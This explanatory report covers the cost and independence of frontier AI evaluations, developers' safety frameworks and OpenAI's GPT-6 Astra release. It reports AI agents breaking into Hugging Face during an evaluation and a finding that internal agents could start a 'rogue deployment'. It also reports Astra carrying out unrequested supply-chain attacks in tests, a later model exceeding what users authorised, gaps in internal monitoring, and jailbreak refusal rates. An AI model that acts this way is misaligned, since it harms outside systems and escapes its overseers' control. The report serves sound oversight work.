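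Developers can also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI and will work on detecting biological threats. Credits on this scale could pay for many tests, but an evaluator who relied on them would have a conflict of interest.

### What makes a test expensive

Of the costs of testing, computing grows most directly with thoroughness. Evaluators pay for each attempt at each task and may have to repeat the whole set on several versions of a model. Longer tasks cost more because the model runs for longer. Axios reports that computing costs are making tests of models' security skills prohibitively expensive.

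AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper cyber tests, which use less computing, can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that runs out of computing time halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that could never have finished it. AISI therefore wants readers to interpret every estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce it.

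Specialists are expensive too, because the people who can design these tests could earn more in industry. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress that this makes recruitment especially difficult for a government testing body. He suggested that experts could serve limited "tours of duty".

Higher salaries would not remove every obstacle to hiring. Obernolte also proposed lifting a legal cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may employ, but withdrew that amendment too. In Britain, rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Security clearance is slow, and its rules can prevent experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

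Evaluators also need human results for comparison. If a task takes a skilled person a week, each result costs a week's pay, and one person's result may not be typical. This cost rises as models improve, because evaluators have to set longer tasks to find the limit of what the models can do.

Human uplift studies in a laboratory are expensive for a different reason, because evaluators need enough participants to tell a real difference from luck. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

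*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, at the customary 5 per cent significance level.

If 10 per cent of beginners can complete a harmless laboratory task with internet search alone, and 20 per cent can with the model's help, a trial needs about 196 people per group to detect the difference. At an assumed $5,000 per participant for pay, laboratory space, materials and supervision, it would cost nearly $2 million. If the model raised the success rate to 40 per cent, 29 people per group would be enough and the trial would cost about $290,000. A small trial can detect a large effect, but it could easily miss a doubling of a beginner's chances.

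Cyber evaluators may also have to buy information about software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Published flaws are less useful because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. To build the test responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would need to buy information about unpublished flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

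One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but the model would be probing other people's systems.

### An estimate for one cyber test

The estimate below is for a test like the one EquiStamp described. The price of the flaws comes from Canal, and every other number is an illustrative assumption.

| Item | Quantity and price | Basis | Cost |
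|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished flaws | 20 at $50,000–100,000 each | Number assumed; price from Canal | $1 million–2 million |
| Building the test | 3 engineers for six months, each costing $300,000 a year | Assumed | $450,000 |
| Human comparison | 2 specialists per flaw, 40 hours each, at $150 an hour | Assumed | $240,000 |
| Running it on one model | 10 attempts per flaw at $500 each | Assumed | $100,000 |
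| **Total** | | | **about $1.8 million–2.8 million** |

This single test would use 18 to 28 per cent of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and 2 to 4 per cent of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27. Most of the money would go towards building the test. Testing a second model would cost only another $100,000, provided the flaws were still secret. Once a software maker publishes and repairs a flaw, the evaluator may need to buy a replacement.

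Ten attempts per flaw are too few to rule out a rare success. To conclude that the model's success rate is below about 1 per cent, evaluators would need about 300 straight failures per flaw, or 6,000 attempts in all. At $500 per attempt, the testing would cost $3 million per model, which is more than the flaws cost.

The price per attempt is the weakest assumption, because it depends heavily on the model and how long it runs. The 6,000 attempts would cost $300,000 at $50 each and $30 million at $5,000 each.

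A model that fails to exploit any of the 20 flaws may still be able to exploit up to 14 per cent of flaws of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that the 20 are a random sample and that the model had enough attempts at each. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would require 59 flaws, which would cost between $3 million and $5.9 million at Canal's prices. A limit of 1 per cent would require 299 flaws and cost $15 million to $30 million.

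Evaluators can reduce these costs. They could write new flaws into copies of existing software, which would take specialists' time but avoid the exploit market. These artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones, however. Evaluators could also run ten attempts on every flaw and save the longer series for those where the model came close, but this may miss flaws on which the model succeeds only rarely.

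### Whether more money would make testing adequate

A larger budget does not guarantee more time with a model. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, while CAISI, with far less money, had a one-week window.

The developer's rate limits also restrict how fast evaluators can spend a computing budget. The cap in the earlier example allowed five four-hour attempts at once, so the 6,000 attempts would take 200 days. An evaluator with $3 million for computing and six days with the model could make just 180 attempts, which would cost $90,000.

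CAISI's team is small, but Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. However, Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI in what OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models.

That comparison is weak evidence that AISI's extra money and staff produce more findings. The companies decide which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported some privately. AISI also works closely with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, so its budget is not its only advantage.

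Budgets have a clearer effect on how many models an institute can test thoroughly. If CAISI ran the 300-attempt version of the cyber test on six new models a year, computing alone would cost $18 million at the assumed price. That would leave only $2 million of the $20 million in the House bill for staff and all other tests, including biology. With $100 million, CAISI could afford this test and several others of similar cost. With its current appropriation, it has to test either fewer models or each one less thoroughly, unless developers give it free computing.

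Money is most useful before a testing window opens. In the estimate, $1.7 million to $2.7 million pays for engineers, human comparisons and work on flaws, none of which requires access to the new model. An evaluator who has finished this work can use a short window to run the test rather than build it. When a model requires new experiments, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for Apollo Research, the evaluator needs both staff and enough time.

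## Who sets the terms and how independent evaluators are

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the developer can change the terms or end the arrangement. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributed short testing windows, restricted connections and even the expense of benchmarks to this dependence.

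An evaluator usually has more to lose than the developer if they cannot agree on terms. The evaluator can still test the model after its release, but by then the developer has already decided to release it, and ordinary customers do not get a helpful-only version. The developer still has its own tests, and perhaps those of another evaluator. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4.6 without an assessment from Apollo Research.

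Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms", so evaluators have to decide which terms they can accept with dignity. He thinks changing this would take a law requiring outside evaluations and stating how extensive they should be. Conrad Stosz is head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. He said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient, though he considers their results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, says they engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which the developer judges.

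Chan worked for an evaluator, Kokotajlo wants a legal mandate, and Stosz speaks for evaluators as a group, so all three have reasons to stress the imbalance. Their testimony is good evidence that people in the field feel pressure to please developers, but it cannot show how often that pressure changes a result. None of the three names, in these statements, an evaluator who lost access because of a finding.

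Developers have less power over outside evaluators after a public accident, when they need a credible outsider more than usual. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate.

### METR's account of its own ties

In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models, and its use of companies' products without paying for all the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people on the project covered by the disclosure have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. METR says it takes no other payment from these companies or their employees and controls its own research methods.

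The free computing could be worth millions of dollars, judging by the earlier estimate for a single cyber test. METR calls the free tokens (the units of text companies bill by) it receives "significant" but does not put a value on them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes further and describes how METR's relationship with the companies it evaluated affected its work. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without public notice. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. The public version leaves out some details that supported the main conclusions and does not tell readers they were removed. METR showed the companies a draft a week before the planned publication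 date, but told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval.

These admissions are stronger evidence than general complaints about bargaining power because they concern specific decisions and reflect badly on the organisation that made them. Readers still do not know what the missing claims were or how much they mattered. Because companies could leave the project silently, outsiders also cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

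METR's main remedy for redactions is to tell readers how they affected a report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR (2025) similarly checked the redactions in an Anthropic risk report and found them justified on balance. Such statements help, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about material that only METR and the company have seen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a confidentiality policy with six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets.

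### Three ways to pay evaluators

Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay fair market value for its work and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also turns down separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

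The advantage of a fee is that the company creating the risk pays to have it examined, and the evaluator earns more when it does more testing. Apollo's rules forbid a bonus for favourable findings, but Apollo can still hope for another contract. There are also few leading developers to work for. An evaluator with three equal clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with a third of a per cent for an accounting firm with 300 equal clients.

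METR relies on donations instead and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, though the commitments may cover several years.

Donations let METR work without charging AI companies, but it still needs their models and uses computing they provide for free. Donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may also be more interested in alarming findings than in reassuring ones, and an evaluator who expects to apply for another grant has some reason to keep their concerns in mind. This would bias the evaluator toward finding danger, the opposite of the bias a developer's fee would create.

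Governments fund AISI and CAISI, so developers cannot threaten their income. Ministers and legislators can still cut their budgets, and a government that hopes to attract investment from AI companies may not welcome a damaging report about one of them. Public funding also does not guarantee access to developers' models.

Evaluators can combine these funding sources. METR lists AISI among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. An evaluator with several funders whose interests differ depends less on any one of them. Developers could also all pay into a common fund, with an independent body assigning the evaluators. This would stop a company from choosing and paying its own evaluator, but the company would still decide what the evaluator could see unless it gave up that power too.

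### What AEF-1 asks for and leaves open

The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The evaluators who helped develop the standard, AEF-1, include SecureBio and, by its own account, METR.

According to NPR, AEF-1 includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. Evaluators who follow it have to tell readers about their ties to the company. They also have to disclose the conditions of the test, as SecureBio did with Astra. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1.

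Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but it does not remove the conflict of interest or lengthen the test. AEF-1 also places no duty on developers when evaluators adopt it. An evaluator who would find the standard's questions embarrassing can decline to adopt it, and a developer can still hire that evaluator. AEF-1 is most useful when several evaluators follow it, because readers can then compare the conditions different companies offer and notice when an evaluator leaves a question unanswered.

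### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been the company's technical point of contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

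The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives a detailed account from both sides. The scope of METR's investigation had caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. OpenAI later suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages when chatting with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

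OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

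The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

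Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers wrote on 8 October that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outsiders. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

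The public evidence does not show who is right. Both sides have an interest in being believed, OpenAI has not published its findings, and the messages that might have settled it may no longer exist. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi largely sides with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have legal and practical reasons for keeping a good justification private.

The dismissals could discourage cooperation with evaluators, whatever the reason for them. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but the fear is plausible when nobody knows which conversations broke the rules. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has done something like this in its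 agreement with METR, which says staff should share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to cut METR's access. So far OpenAI has continued to work with outsiders. On 22 October METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, though that work may have begun before the dismissals. By November OpenAI had agreed to give four outside groups deep access.

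On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is correct, commercial deadlines constrained the company's own testers as well as outside evaluators.

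### Expertise and ties in a small field

Some people in the field reply that close ties are unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. In the OpenAI case, for example, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning before they joined the company. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Greenblatt has since joined METR's staff.

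Bloomfield's reply explains why evaluators have friends and former colleagues at AI companies. An organisation that excluded everyone with such a tie might have nobody left who could do the work, and METR says it weighs "required skills and potential bias" under its conflict policy. But the size of the field does not explain why a company should control redactions or why an evaluator should depend on that company for free computing. Developers could change those terms without waiting for more experts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can evaluate models too. These groups would add people with fewer industry ties, but they would also need developers' permission to test a model before release.

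Evaluators have also published findings unfavorable to companies. METR concluded from a study of four companies that AI agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR uses this term for a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR also found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and in OpenAI's in October. The October project became public after METR's damaging report on the Hugging Face attack. SecureBio, too, got access to Astra after reporting weak safeguards in GPT-5.6 Sol.

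These cases suggest that one bad result does not necessarily end an evaluator's access. They are weaker evidence about smaller compromises, because METR held back unflattering claims in the same study that produced the "rogue deployment" finding. An evaluator can report a serious danger and still soften other parts of the report. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing evaluators' drafts and raw results with what they published.

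### The comparison with financial audit

Companies also pay the accounting firms that audit their books, and this has sometimes gone badly. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed the relationship between auditors and clients.

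Companies listed on American stock exchanges pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms. These rules make it harder for managers to reward a friendly auditor or punish a strict one, though bad audits still happen.

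A listed company must also be audited, whereas AI developers have generally been able to choose whether outsiders test a model before release. If the company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that description. A similar rule for AI evaluations would have required a developer to announce its withdrawal from METR's study. It would also have required Apollo's reasons for not assessing Claude Opus 4.6 to be made public, whether or not Anthropic chose to publish them.

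## What developers test and how results affect releases

Developers run most tests for dangerous capabilities themselves and decide what to do about the results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers also largely decide how to interpret the results.

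Developers usually test a model, fix problems and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this cycle to NPR. Each company sets its own rules for the cycle in its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and how it acts on the results.

### Five developers' frameworks

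OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document on legal requirements, calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. Anthropic revises its policy more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year.

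| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Helping novices make known chemical or biological weapons; helping expert teams make new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Timing | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model |
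| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and an oversight trust in some cases |
| Outside testing | Outside researchers take part in some deeper assessments | "As appropriate" |

The most obvious difference is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold and Anthropic has none. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking skill would therefore cross no threshold in Anthropic's policy.

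Both companies define their thresholds in words and leave staff to judge whether a model has reached them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard this is. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, making overall progress ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

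In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps.

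Neither company promises that outsiders will test every model before release. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can also request a review. The reviewers assess Anthropic's written report and do not have to test the model. They have 30 days to comment, and the board may see the report before they finish. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a similar arrangement at its member companies, in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may contribute to either stage.

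*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the best comparison of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks, which it graded in their 2025 versions. Google DeepMind covered the widest range of dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that does AI research. However, it left itself a lot of discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to the abilities that could cause them. One outcome was a fully automated attack on a large company's network that had all its security updates and required more than a password to log in.

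xAI had included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model scored above the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. SaferAI found that most of the companies it studied did not make clear who had the final say or a veto over major decisions.

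### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the protections each one required, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, limited that commitment to two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold.

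Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

If three companies were close to building such a model and one of them had weak safeguards, Anthropic would not be committed to delaying, because it would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. Neither commitment covers a model that could help beginners make a biological weapon but could not automate research. Anthropic promises to keep or strengthen its current protections against that danger, but not to wait if they prove inadequate. Anthropic says in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing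 in other cases.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may be less safe. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

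Anthropic's argument is serious, but a promise to pause matters most when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors, and the new policy allows the company to continue in that case if it discloses its reasoning. If it justifies continuing largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, it must publish the comparison and get approval from its board and the trust. People outside the company can then criticise the decision but cannot stop it.

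OpenAI has a comparable exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. SaferAI warns that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry, since each release gives the next company a reason to relax its rules. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review in July 2026 found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

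### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's study graded twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Scores range from 0 per cent, for a criterion that the company's framework does not mention, to 100 per cent, for one that it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

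| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A typical company could therefore score much higher by adopting measures that at least one competitor has already put in writing. Other weaknesses are common across the industry. No company scored above 10 per cent for searching for kinds of danger it had not already listed, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

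The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score well while ignoring its own detailed promises, and careful procedures that were never published would earn a bad score. The study also doesn't judge the quality of the processes a framework describes, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. When SaferAI published an earlier round in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that it left out some of the company's safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Other graders, who also count published research and system cards, rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

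Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, from May 2025, so it does not reflect the new pause commitments. The rewrite could have reversed Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, because each group counts for a quarter of the total and a loss of four points in one group would erase the lead. The new text may lose points for weakening the commitment to pause and gain some for its rules on outside review, but nobody can tell the net effect without grading it.

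### When precaution makes up for weak tests

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may treat the model as if it had that capability, which is known as precautionary classification. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. As a precaution, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This did not require it to delay the release.

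Safeguards can reduce expected harm even when tests do not settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose tests leave a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 30 per cent of the harm that capability would cause. Safeguards that prevent 90 per cent of the harm reduce this figure to 3 per cent. To get expected harm that low without safeguards, the developer would need evidence that the chance of the capability was only 3 per cent, and a few days of testing may not provide that.

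Precaution therefore works well when tests are inconclusive and safeguards are good, but it does nothing when a weak test gives false reassurance. If the developer in the example wrongly concludes that the probability is 1 per cent and adds no safeguards, the expected harm is still 0.3*H*. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring proof that a model is far below the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2024, but the company's own staff still decide what counts as proof.

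Precaution also shifts much of the burden from testing the model to testing its safeguards. If the safeguards in the example prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.24*H* and the precaution has achieved little. Safeguards added at release cannot undo harm the model caused during development, and a framework cannot trigger safeguards for a danger it does not cover.

Developers also have reasons to avoid the higher classification. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Stronger safeguards also interrupt legitimate customers. A company that expects these effects may be slow to admit that it cannot rule a capability out.

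### GPT-6 Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal.

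As a result of the announcement, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use in which the model could take actions. Staff now had to stop an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

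OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, which it linked to both Astra's test results and its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects this decision with the attack.

On 1 September, after 25 days of further work, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about those flaws in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments,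 it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is strong evidence of dangerous skill, although OpenAI has not published how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the Critical threshold "extremely high". A high threshold makes early precaution more important, because a model that certainly meets it can already do great damage. If OpenAI had waited for its final determination, its staff could have used Astra for 25 more days without the extra controls.

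OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. It had decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Customers could use the model for general work, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The classification therefore restricted how most customers could use Astra but did not prevent its release. On 5 November the company released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to vetted customers only. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

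The decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, but the refusal rate alone would still be a poor defence against a persistent attacker, so the release relied heavily on OpenAI's classifiers and its investigations of suspicious accounts.

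OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack other systems without being asked. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published findings that complicate this claim. The British institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a full simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, tampering with software that its targets relied on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated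 supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as a willingness to exceed the task. Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it was better at hacking. The scenarios also differed, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning the general rule. Ordinary customers use Astra with safeguards on, so AISI's 29.2 per cent does not predict how often it would carry out such attacks for them, but the figure does show that OpenAI's result of zero did not hold in a different setting.

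AISI worked with a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known the result before release. Customers and other governments could not take the published findings into account until Astra had been available for more than three weeks.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

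Test results led OpenAI to add safeguards to Astra and limit some of its uses before releasing it, and to stop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The main concern with Astra was its skill at hacking, and OpenAI could restrict access to that skill. A tendency to exceed instructions is harder to contain, because it can appear in ordinary work for an honest customer.

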